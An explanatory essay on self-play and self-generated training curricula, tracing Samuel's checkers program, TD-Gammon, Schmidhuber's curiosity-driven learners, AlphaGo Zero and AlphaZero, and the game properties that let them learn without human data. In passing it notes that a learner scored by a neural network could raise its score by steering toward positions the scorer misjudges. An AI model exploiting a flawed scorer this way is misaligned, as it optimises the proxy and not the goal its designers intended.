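# Self-play and self-generated curricula: can AI systems make their own training environments?

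## What does it mean for a learner to make its own training environment?

Self-play trains an AI system with a copy, or an earlier version, of itself as its opponent or partner. In a self-generated curriculum, the system also produces the tasks it practises on, and so determines their difficulty and order. Researchers have tried both for decades, mostly on games. The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. It reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without studying any human games. People often cite it as evidence that AI systems could one day produce all the training material they need.

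### Learning from reward and learning from examples

Most of these systems use reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines it as learning how to map situations to actions so as to get the most reward. The learner acts in an environment, which is whatever responds to its actions, such as a game or a program that runs code. At each step it observes the situation and uses a rule, called its policy, to choose an action. The policy is now usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. The environment sometimes returns a reward, a number that measures how well the learner did, and training shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward.

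The learner has to find out which actions are right by trying them, because nobody tells it. This is hard because the reward often comes late. A player who loses a long game learns only that something went wrong, and has to work out which of its many moves caused the loss. Another difficulty is that the learner has to spend some of its time on actions it has never tried, instead of those that already work fairly well, or it will never discover anything better.

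The main alternative is supervised learning, or imitation. People collect situations, label each with the correct response, and adjust the learner until its responses match. This is usually quicker when good examples are plentiful, because each one includes the full answer. But someone has to produce the examples, and the learner copies any errors in them, even when the examples come from experts. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that within 20 years, backgammon experts had abandoned many beliefs that nearly all of them once held.

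A system that learns from reward can in principle surpass its teachers, but it needs an environment to practise in, and in most fields that is hard to provide.

### What an environment has to supply

A training environment has to supply four things: tasks, the consequences of actions, a score, and a suitable level of difficulty. A school supplies the same four to a chemistry student. It sets the questions, provides a laboratory where reactions happen regardless of what she expects, marks her work, and starts her on the easy topics. A learner that makes its own training environment is like a student whose school has closed, so she has to write, sit and mark her own exams.

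A student who writes her own exam questions can ask only about what has already occurred to her, so a topic missing from her notes will be missing from every exam she writes. An AI system that makes its own tasks, such as mathematical problems, programs to write or positions to play from, needs a way to keep producing tasks that differ from the old ones in ways that matter. This is rarely a problem in a single board game, because the task is always to win and the opponent's moves provide the variety.

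The laboratory is harder to replace. Without it, the student must work out on paper what would happen if she mixed two solutions, and if she has misunderstood the reaction, she will go on to study the wrong result. AI researchers use a simulator, a program that computes what follows from an action, so that the system can practise without contact with the outside world. People can write the simulator themselves when they know the rules, as they do for chess. Otherwise the system can learn to predict what its actions lead to and practise using those predictions, but then, like the student, it risks learning from wrong results.

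A student marking her own work can mark some answers reliably even when she is shaky on the subject. She can check whether a chemical equation balances by counting the atoms on each side. But she can judge her essay on why heat speeds up a reaction only by what she already believes, so she will probably repeat in the marking any mistake she made in the answer. In machine learning, a verifier is whatever decides whether an answer is right. It may be the rules of a game, a computer that runs a piece of code, a program that checks proofs, or another AI model. Of these, only the AI model can misjudge an answer because it has learned something false, as the student can.

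A learner that makes its own tasks must also get their difficulty right. A student learns nothing from a test on which she gets everything right, or from one she cannot begin to answer. She needs questions slightly beyond her ability, so she has to keep track of her limits and adjust the questions as she improves. The order and difficulty of the tasks a learner meets make up its curriculum. Self-play produces a curriculum with almost no extra work, because an opponent that is a copy of the learner is about as strong as the learner and improves at the same pace. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, describes self-play methods as ones that teach themselves which examples to learn from. However, the copy shares the learner's blind spots and may never exploit a mistake that any unrelated opponent would.

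A training environment is self-generated (sometimes called "endogenous") when its tasks, opponents or scoring come from the learning system rather than from people. An environment can be partly self-generated, as when a student writes her own questions but has a teacher mark her answers. The early systems all combined parts made by the learner with parts supplied by people.

### Samuel's checkers player

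Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, published the first well-known case in 1959. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* describes his program, which looked several moves ahead and scored each resulting board. It chose its move by assuming the opponent would always make the reply that was worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces on each side and how freely they could move, and the program learned by finding better weights.

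Samuel first had one program learn while playing both sides, with little success. He then split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights as it played, while Beta kept the same weights throughout each game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights, so Alpha next had to beat its improved self. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after usually three of these the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it unstuck. The learning was erratic at first. A lucky win could give Beta poor weights, so Samuel later required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it.

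In 8 or 10 hours of machine play, a program of this sort could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote it. The result was still modest, since fairly good amateurs who played it partway through the first tests agreed that it was "tricky but beatable".

Self-play gave Samuel's program its opponent and its level of difficulty, but people supplied the rest. Samuel wrote the rules of checkers into the program and drew up a list of 38 features, from which it used 16 at a time. He wanted the program to invent its own features but found no satisfactory way to make it do so.

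Samuel also fixed one part of the score by hand. Alpha learned by comparing the score it had given a board with the score it obtained after looking further ahead, then changing its weights to bring the two closer together. Samuel noted that such a program, left to itself, could settle on a feature that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Its scores would then agree perfectly but have nothing to do with who was winning. To prevent this, he made the program always count the advantage in pieces, and he set the sign of that term himself. With the sign reversed, the program would have become better and better at giving its pieces away.

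### TD-Gammon

More than thirty years later Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, got much further with backgammon. His program TD-Gammon was a neural network that looked at a board and estimated how the game would end. It chose the moves for both sides, each time taking the one with the best estimate for the side to move, and after every move it corrected itself by this formula:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

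Here w stands for the network's weights and Y(t) for its estimate at move t. The bracket is the change in the estimate from one move to the next. The gradient ∇Y(k) shows which way to shift the weights to raise the estimate made at move k. The small constant α sets the size of the step, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far back into the game the correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. The formula therefore moves each estimate towards the one after it, and the last towards the actual result. Samuel's method was similar, but this one corrects the estimates using the game's final result and doesn't need anyone to fix a term by hand.

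The network started with random weights, so it played randomly at first. Its early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with about 50 or 60 in human games. But after 200,000 games, a version that saw only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, even though Neurogammon had learned from recorded expert games and used features designed by people. For its time, this was a good test of self-play against imitation.

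It was only an intermediate level of play, however. The versions that challenged the best humans also used Neurogammon's hand-made features. In 1991 the first of them lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players, and a later one lost by a single point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Experts came to trust its play enough to give up an opening move most of them had favoured for 30 years. TD-Gammon showed that self-play could replace expert games, but it still needed expert knowledge of what to look for on the board to go from a decent player to a great one.

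Tesauro partly credited the dice for the network's success. Dice rolls led to positions that neither side would have chosen, so the network saw a much wider range of positions than it would have otherwise. They also helped bring games to an end, even when the moves were random. He warned that in a game without chance, a program might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that does well against itself. Researchers had already seen self-play go wrong in checkers and Go.

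### Learners that invent their own problems

Samuel and Tesauro each picked the game their program learned to play. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist in Switzerland, has worked since 1990 on learners that pick their own problems. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) recounts the history of this work. The 1990 system had two neural networks. One took actions, the other predicted the results, and the first earned reward whenever the second was wrong. This zero-sum game, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss, drives the acting network towards whatever the predictor hasn't learned yet.

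A learner rewarded for its prediction errors may watch television static forever, because nobody can predict static and the errors never stop. In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding *improvement* in the predictions instead. Static then earns no reward, since the predictions never get better, and neither does anything the learner already knows. The learner is rewarded only for material it can currently learn, which is more or less what a good teacher would choose. In a 1997 version, two learners bet against each other on the yes-or-no outcomes of small computations, and the machine settled each bet by running the computation.

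The most explicit design is PowerPlay, which Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, modelled on the play of infants. PowerPlay searches for a new task and a change to the solver together, and accepts the first pair it finds that meets three conditions:

1. The old solver cannot do the new task.
2. The changed solver can.
3. The changed solver can still do every task it learned before.

Each task comes with a procedure for checking whether the solver has succeeded. The search takes whatever is quickest to find and check, so it tends to choose the simplest task the solver cannot yet do. Our student would write the easiest question she cannot yet answer, learn to answer it, and then retake all her old exam papers to check that she had forgotten nothing.

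In principle, this covers tasks, scoring and difficulty with hardly any human help, but a learner can excel at its own tasks and still fail at problems that come from outside. Schmidhuber left open under what conditions self-made tasks help a system solve outside problems faster. He also conceded that a long run of easy discoveries might keep the system from hard ones, at least for a while.

### Why the question has come back

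Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learned very differently. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training, they learn to predict an enormous body of mostly human text. Developers then refine the models with examples and preferences from people, and with exercises that people have written or collected. All of this material is limited, because experts write only so much, good exercises take skilled work, and it is hard to see how people could keep setting useful problems for a system that knows more than they do.

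Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the best-known case for moving beyond human data. David Silver led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, and Richard Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. They expect the next generation of AI systems to learn mostly from their own experience. They write that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge available from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). According to VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*, the new data would have to keep improving as the learner gets stronger. Self-play can provide such data because the opponent improves along with the learner.

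Investors take the idea seriously. Silver's start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, hopes to build superintelligence with the methods of the game-playing programs. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, put its value at $5 billion, and the British fund Sovereign AI (2026) has backed it. But Sutton seems to want AI systems to learn from experience without manufacturing it. On a podcast page, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" and say the world is far more complex than any simulator.

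Can AI systems replace human text and human-made tasks with their own, as AlphaGo Zero replaced human games with self-play? The answer depends a good deal on how much of AlphaGo Zero's success came from the method and how much from the game of Go. It also affects how capable such systems can become, and whether AI progress could speed up sharply once AI does the research.

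## How did AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn without human games?

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's first strong Go programs, versions of AlphaGo, started by copying the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. One version beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and another beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without copying human moves. It started with random weights and was given little more than the rules, so at first it played at random.

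Its training repeats four steps:

1. A neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. A search uses these numbers to look ahead, and returns better move probabilities.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself, with the search choosing every move, and the rules decide who won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its numbers come closer to the search's probabilities and to the actual result.

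The adjusted network makes the next searches stronger, and those searches give the network better examples to learn from. This cycle repeats over millions of games.

### The network and the search

For a position s, the network outputs (p, v) = f(s). The list p contains 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value v estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

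The program doesn't play the move with the highest p. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree, at every step taking the move a with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

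U(s, a) = k · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)), summed over all legal moves b

N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and P(s, a) is the probability the network gave it. Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move. The constant k sets how much the search explores.

Q steers the search towards moves that have turned out well so far. U is a bonus for moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries them. The search therefore mostly follows the network's probabilities early on and Q later.

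When a simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the program adds it and runs the network on it once. It then goes back up the path, adding one to N for every move and updating each Q with the new value. A good result for one player counts as a bad one for the other. If the simulation reaches the end of a game, the program uses the exact result given by the rules instead of an estimate.

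After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities π. Each move's probability is proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is its visit count and τ is the temperature. At τ = 1, each move's probability equals its share of the visits. As τ approaches 0, the probability of the most visited move approaches 1.

### A small example

Suppose a position has only three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search then runs its 1,600 simulations and ends with these counts:

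| Move | Network's probability p | Visits | Bonus U at the end (k = 1) | Search probability π (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 400 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 1,100 | 0.011 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.2 | 100 | 0.079 | 0.06 |

Move A had the best start, but B ended up with most of the visits because the positions after it turned out better. The search always takes the move with the highest Q + U, and each visit lowers that move's bonus, U, so the three moves' totals stay roughly level. The bonuses in the table therefore imply that B's average value is only about 0.04 higher than A's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

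Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives an example of how this happens. The network may favour a move that wins a pawn. The search then finds that the opponent has a dangerous reply, lowers its estimate for the move, and visits a safer move more often.

Once the game is over, the program labels every position in it with z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce this loss:

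l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² measures how far the predicted result was from the actual one. If the network gave our position a value of 0.2, this term is 1.44 after a loss and 0.64 after a win. The term −π · log p is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. In the example, it is about 1.10 before training and would fall to 0.78 if the network learned to give exactly 0.25, 0.69 and 0.06. The last term, with a very small constant c, keeps the weights from growing large, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular positions.

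### Why the program's own play can teach it

The network can improve by copying its own output because that output comes from a long calculation and is better than what it could produce in one step. A student can do much the same without a teacher. She writes down her first answer to a problem, spends an hour working the problem through, and corrects her answer. If she then studies the corrected answer, her first answer to the next problem of that kind will probably be better, and an hour's work on it will take her further.

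The search gets its extra information from looking ahead. Positions later in the game are usually easier to judge, and the program can use the rules to work out exactly which positions its moves lead to. Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The fully trained network scored 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with the search. Braun found a similar gain in a much smaller chess program, on a different rating scale. It scored 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move and 3,251 with 100,000. The first 100 simulations gave about half of the total gain, so even a short search can produce moves that are worth copying.

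This works only while the value estimates are accurate enough, as *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out, because a search that follows bad estimates will recommend bad moves. An untrained network's estimates are useless, so at the start the only reliable information is the final score. The network probably learns first to judge positions near the end, where the winner is almost settled, and searches from earlier positions then use what it has learned. The same paper notes that results are scarce. A game of 200 moves gives the network 200 sets of search probabilities to learn from but only one independent result, so it may learn values more slowly.

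Other ways of looking ahead may work about as well. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained networks on Connect Four and a small version of Hex without tree search. They looked one move ahead and moved each position's estimated value towards that of the best position reachable in that move, much as TD-Gammon moved each estimate towards the next. Perfect solvers exist for both games, so they could measure the errors exactly. Their networks learned more accurate values than an AlphaZero program trained on the same number of positions, with far less computation. Tree search was still useful after training for turning those values into strong moves. Both games are much smaller than full-sized Go, but early tests on a 9 by 9 Go board also went well.

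### How AlphaGo Zero kept its games varied

Tesauro had warned that in a game without dice, a self-taught program might reach only a narrow range of positions. Go has no dice, so the designers added their own randomness.

For the first 30 moves of each training game, the program picked its moves at random in proportion to the visit counts. In the example, it would play B 69% of the time, A 25% and C 6%. After move 30, it always played the most visited move. Its games therefore varied early on, while the later moves were as strong as the program could make them.

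The program also added noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search. It used

P(s, a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

where the η are random numbers that add up to 1, with a few moves usually getting most of the total. Without the noise, a good move that the network considered very unlikely could stay hidden for good. The search would hardly try it, so it would get few visits, and the network would learn from those visits that the move was indeed unlikely. With the noise, a move with a probability of 0.001 can rise to about 0.1 and get a proper trial. If the move is bad, its Q stays low and the search still rejects it.

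AlphaGo Zero also protected the quality of its training games by testing new networks before using them. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The best network then generated the next 25,000 training games. Two equally strong networks would produce such a result by luck only about 2% of the time, so the program rarely switched to a network that was no stronger. Silver and colleagues report that learning went smoothly, without the swings and forgetting that earlier self-play research had suggested. The test may not have been essential, because AlphaZero later did without it.

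### AlphaGo Zero's results

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol and had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol games, with two hours of thinking time for each player. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

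Three hours into this run, AlphaGo Zero greedily captured stones, much as a human beginner does. By 19 hours its games showed a grasp of influence, territory and which groups of stones can survive. It discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred new variations on them. It understood "ladders", long zigzag chases across the board, only much later in training, although human beginners learn them in their first lessons.

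A second run used a network about twice as deep and lasted 40 days, with 29 million games. This version of AlphaGo Zero won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but had first trained on human games and also used features designed by people.

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 partly because it had a better network, so the score overstates how much it gained by giving up human games. Silver and colleagues compared four network designs by training them on the same self-play games. A newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and using one network for both move probabilities and value, instead of AlphaGo Lee's two, added about 600 more. At the end of its second run, AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, so network design could account for a large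 part of the gap.

### The comparison with human games

Silver and colleagues also trained a network identical in design to AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves in human amateur games from the online Go server KGS. This let them separate the effect of the training data from that of the network design. After three days of training, they combined the network with the same kind of search and compared the resulting player with AlphaGo Zero at each stage of its three-day run.

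The human-trained player was better at first because AlphaGo Zero started out moving almost at random. AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours and ended up much stronger, but never became as good at predicting human moves. On a set of professional games, the human-trained network correctly predicted 54.3% of moves, and AlphaGo Zero's network 49.0%. AlphaGo Zero's greater strength despite its lower accuracy suggests that it had learned to play somewhat differently from people.

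According to the text of the AlphaGo Zero paper, the human-trained network also predicted the winners of professional games better, but the table at the end lists a larger error for it, 0.207 against 0.177 for AlphaGo Zero. If the table is right, AlphaGo Zero was better at judging who was winning in human games, although it had trained on none.

The experiment is good evidence that self-play beats pure imitation in Go. It is weaker evidence that training on human games is harmful, because the human-trained network never went on to improve through self-play. AlphaGo Master trained on human games and then through self-play, and it still lost to AlphaGo Zero, but it also used hand-designed features, so the result is hard to interpret. Human games clearly gave the network a faster start, but self-play caught up in less than a day of training.

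### AlphaZero: the same method for three games

AlphaGo Zero could have been a special case, since Go suits this kind of network unusually well. The rules are the same everywhere on the board, and rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference to play. Neither is true of chess or shogi (Japanese chess), where pawns move only forwards. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) tested a more general version, AlphaZero, on all three games.

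AlphaZero made several changes to the method:

- It predicts the expected result, with a draw counting as 0, because chess and shogi games can end in draws.
- It makes no use of the symmetries of the board, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight training positions for every one it played.
- It has no 55% test. A single network keeps learning, and its latest version plays all the training games.
- It uses almost the same settings for every game. The main exception is the noise, which depends on how many legal moves a position typically has.

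The algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so the chess network learned nothing about shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *AlphaZero*, a blog post on the final results, that AI systems which master one skill often fail when the task changes even slightly.

For each game, 5,000 TPUs generated the self-play games and another 64 trained the network. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move, half as many as AlphaGo Zero. These are the figures from the 2017 paper, with each opponent in a match of 100 games:

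| Game | Training games | Training time | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 | – | 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that combined knowledge from human experts with very fast search. Stockfish examined 70 million chess positions per second, and AlphaZero only 80,000. AlphaZero made up for this by using its network to concentrate on the most promising moves. Silver and colleagues also suggest that AlphaZero's search copes better with a network's errors because it averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel out. Stockfish's type of search chooses a move based on the single best line of play it finds, so one badly misjudged position can decide the move.

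Critics objected to the chess result because each program had exactly one minute per move, which prevented Stockfish from saving time for difficult positions, and because Stockfish had little memory for the number of processors it used. Silver, Hubert and colleagues addressed most of these objections with a longer match in the final version of the paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and repeated training runs reached similar strength.

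The Go figures in the AlphaZero paper changed between the 2017 and 2018 versions. In a post to a computer Go mailing list, *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, Yamashita (2019) noticed that the training had grown from 21 million games in 34 hours to 140 million in 13 days. AlphaZero's win rate against AlphaGo Zero rose only from 60% to 61%.

### How much computation it took

AlphaZero's chess rating passed Stockfish's after four hours of training. Its nine hours of chess training on 5,000 TPUs amounted to 45,000 TPU-hours, or about five years of work for one chip. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) puts Go training at roughly 1.5 million TPU-hours, partly because every training game started from an empty board and Go games often last more than 250 moves. AlphaZero replaced human games with an enormous number of its own, which was feasible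 only because each game took so little computation.

Later researchers greatly reduced the computation required. Braun trained the chess program described above in two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors, using 3.25 million games. About half of those games started from positions saved from earlier play, where the search had found interesting alternatives. In Go, Wu's program KataGo (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019) needed one-fiftieth of the computation used by similar programs. It learned only from self-play, training for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Much of the reduction came from general improvements that might work for other problems, but some came from techniques specific to Go, so human knowledge of the game could still save a good deal of computation even though it was no longer necessary.

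## Which properties of board games made human data unnecessary?

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but its developers built some knowledge of Go into the program. Silver and colleagues list all of this knowledge in the AlphaGo Zero paper, and someone would have to replace all of it before the program could learn a different game.

### What people built in

The list has four items:

- The complete rules, which the search uses to simulate moves and score finished games. A game ends when both players pass or after 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board.
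- A scoring method called Tromp-Taylor, which differs from the methods people use.
- The shape of the board. The network takes in a position as a 19 by 19 grid, much as an image-recognition network takes in a picture.
- The symmetries of Go. Besides rotation and reflection, these include swapping the colours, which changes nothing apart from the extra points White gets for moving second.

Silver and colleagues' later paper gives a similar list for AlphaZero. It leaves out the symmetries but adds the typical number of legal moves in each game and a rule that very long games of chess or shogi count as draws.

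Both lists are short by the standards of the field. All previous Go programs, for instance, were programmed not to fill in their own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones safe. AlphaGo Zero had no such rule, so it had to learn to avoid ruining its own groups this way.

Human Go players usually stop before they have settled every part of the board, because both can see who owns each area. Before counting, they agree on which stones are "dead", meaning that their owner could not save them, and remove them. For example, if Black has walled off a corner of 20 points and White has one hopeless stone inside it, two people would give Black all 20 points. But a program that has just started learning can't identify dead stones, and if it had to decide which ones to remove, its mistakes would affect the score.

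Tromp-Taylor scoring needs no such judgement. Every stone still on the board counts as alive, and an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. In the example, White's stone earns White one point and stops Black from scoring the other 19 unless Black captures it before the game ends. Even in Go, the designers had to choose rules that suited a machine. Silver and colleagues used Tromp-Taylor scoring in training because human scoring isn't well defined for unfinished positions, and went back to Chinese rules for matches.

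These lists cover only what the designers had to supply. Go, chess and shogi also have helpful properties that nobody had to add. Five properties, some supplied and some already there, explain most of why the programs could do without human games:

1. An exact simulator: the program can work out precisely what follows from any move.
2. An automatic score: fixed rules decide the result of every finished game, and the decision is final.
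3. Two-player zero-sum play: a copy of the learner is always an opponent of the right strength, and beating it is the real goal.
4. Cheap games: the program can play millions of them.
5. Results from random play: even players who move at random produce a winner, so learning can start.

### The simulator and the score

AlphaGo Zero's three-day run took some 1.6 trillion simulations, at 1,600 per move and about 200 moves per game, and all of them followed the real rules. If the program had instead learned to predict the next position and was right 99% of the time, it would have gotten a 50-move line completely right only about 60% of the time, and a 200-move game about 13% of the time. A search that looked far ahead would often have evaluated positions that could never arise.

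Looking ahead in this way also requires perfect information, meaning that both players can see the full state of the game. A poker program may have equally exact rules, but it can't work out what follows from a bet without access to the other player's cards. Silver and colleagues describe their approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information.

The rules also determine the result of each finished game consistently and with almost no computation. If a second neural network had scored the games, AlphaGo Zero could have raised its score by reaching positions that the network scored wrongly, and in millions of games it would probably have found some. The score also measures exactly what the designers wanted, because winning is the whole aim of the game. In many other fields, a score that a computer can calculate is only a proxy for the real aim, as exam marks are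 for understanding chemistry.

### What a game costs

AlphaGo Zero spent 0.4 seconds on each move in training, so a 200-move game took about 80 seconds. At that rate, the 4.9 million games of its three-day run would have taken about 12 years to play one after another, so DeepMind must have run about 1,500 at once. This estimate is rough because the program resigned most games that were clearly lost, while its early, nearly random games probably ran well past 200 moves.

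Chess games were even faster to generate. AlphaZero took 40 milliseconds per move in training, so a game with 90 moves, counting both sides, lasted less than four seconds.

At the pace of the Lee Sedol match, with two hours for each player, 4.9 million games played one after another would take more than 2,000 years, or more than 13,000 if each game took a day. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work, and it's practical only when each game needs a small share of one computer. The method depends on games needing so little computing because each one gives the network only one independent result.

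### Starting from random play

AlphaGo Zero's first games were nonsense, but each had a winner. Stones fill the board, games stop after at most 722 moves, and Tromp-Taylor scoring works on any final position. White's extra points include a half point, which prevents ties. Even when both players move at random, the winner will often have played slightly better, such as by capturing more stones, and the network can learn from this over thousands of games. Tesauro had credited the dice with ending TD-Gammon's random games, and in Go the rules ensure that games end.

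In self-play, one side wins whenever the other loses, so even bad players produce wins to learn from. By contrast, a learner trying to open a safe by guessing a ten-digit combination could fail for years without learning anything, because almost every guess fails in the same way and the learner has no better and worse attempts to compare.

Chess has this property to a lesser degree. Random players often fail to deliver checkmate, and AlphaZero scored overlong games as draws, which give little information about which side played better. But some random games end in checkmate, and those were evidently enough for AlphaZero to start learning.

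### Why a copy is a good opponent

A player learns most from games that either side could win. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain this with the formula behind Elo ratings:

P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α · (f(v) − f(w))))

Here f(v) and f(w) are the two players' ratings, and α sets the scale. The learning signal depends on the slope of this curve, which is how much v's chance of winning changes when v gets slightly better. The slope is greatest when the ratings are equal. With a lead of 800 Elo points, v wins 99% of its games and the slope is about a twenty-fifth of its maximum, so an improvement barely changes v's results. Playing against a copy of itself keeps the learner's rating equal to its opponent's throughout training.

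A well-matched opponent would still be of little use if beating it weren't the real goal. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, explains why two-player zero-sum games have a goal that does not depend on the opponent:

max over p of (min over q of V(p, q)) = min over q of (max over p of V(p, q))

V(p, q) is the first player's average result when the players use strategies p and q, which may include choosing moves at random with fixed probabilities. On the left, the first player commits to a strategy, and the second picks the reply that is worst for the first player. On the right, the second player commits first. The two sides are equal, so a player with the best strategy loses nothing by revealing it. If the game is the same for both players, or each takes each colour once, their shared value is zero. The best strategy then at least breaks even, on average, against every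 opponent.

So perfect play exists, and it can be defined without consulting human players. A program that reached it through self-play alone could face a human champion without having seen a human game. The theorem does not extend to games with three or more players, or to games in which the players share some interests. In those games, a good strategy may depend on the habits of the other players.

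### How self-play can go in circles

The theorem guarantees that a best strategy exists, but not that self-play will find it. Suppose a learner always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. Training against a copy of itself teaches it to play paper, the next round teaches it scissors, and the third teaches it rock again. Each new version always beats the previous one, so it would pass AlphaGo Zero's 55% test, but the learner has not improved. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play assumes a player who beats the latest version will also beat all the earlier ones.

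"Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games" proves that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. The game is described by φ(v, w), which is v's chance of beating w minus one half. The transitive part is f(v) − f(w), the difference between the two players' ratings. In the cyclic part, each player's wins and losses cancel out when averaged over all opponents, as in rock-paper-scissors.

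For example, take three programs, A, B and C, with ratings of 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Add a cycle in which A has an edge of 0.3 over B, B has the same edge over C, and C has it over A:

| Pairing | From the ratings | From the cycle | φ | First program wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.4 | 90% |
| B against C | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.4 | 90% |
| A against C | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 40% |

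Of programs A, B and C, A is the strongest on average and C the weakest, but C beats A in 60% of their games. A learner that starts as C and always switches to a program that beats its current self will move to B, then A, then back to C.

One remedy is to train against a mixture of earlier versions. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always chooses the best reply to its whole record of past play will eventually play each option about a third of the time, and no opponent can beat that mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues tested refinements of this idea on Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing limited resources that is full of cycles. These refinements did far better than plain self-play.

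AlphaGo Zero used no such mixture and still improved steadily. Perfect information doesn't fully explain this, because it only guarantees that Go has a perfect strategy that needs no randomness. No program plays perfectly, and imperfect strategies can form cycles in any game.

### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They argue that games people play for fun look like a spinning top if every possible way of playing is sorted by strength, with the best at the top, and each level is drawn wider the more cycles it contains (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everyone. The middle is wide because many styles of play beat one another in cycles. The shape narrows again towards the top, where style matters less and skill decides most games.

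The middle is very wide. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player first places stones on its own half of the board, in an order that encodes an identity number. Each then reads the other's number, looks up in a table which of them is supposed to win, and plays to win or lose accordingly. The table can contain any set of results, including one that forms a single cycle through all the strategies. Competent players would not play like this, so the proof concerns only weak strategies.

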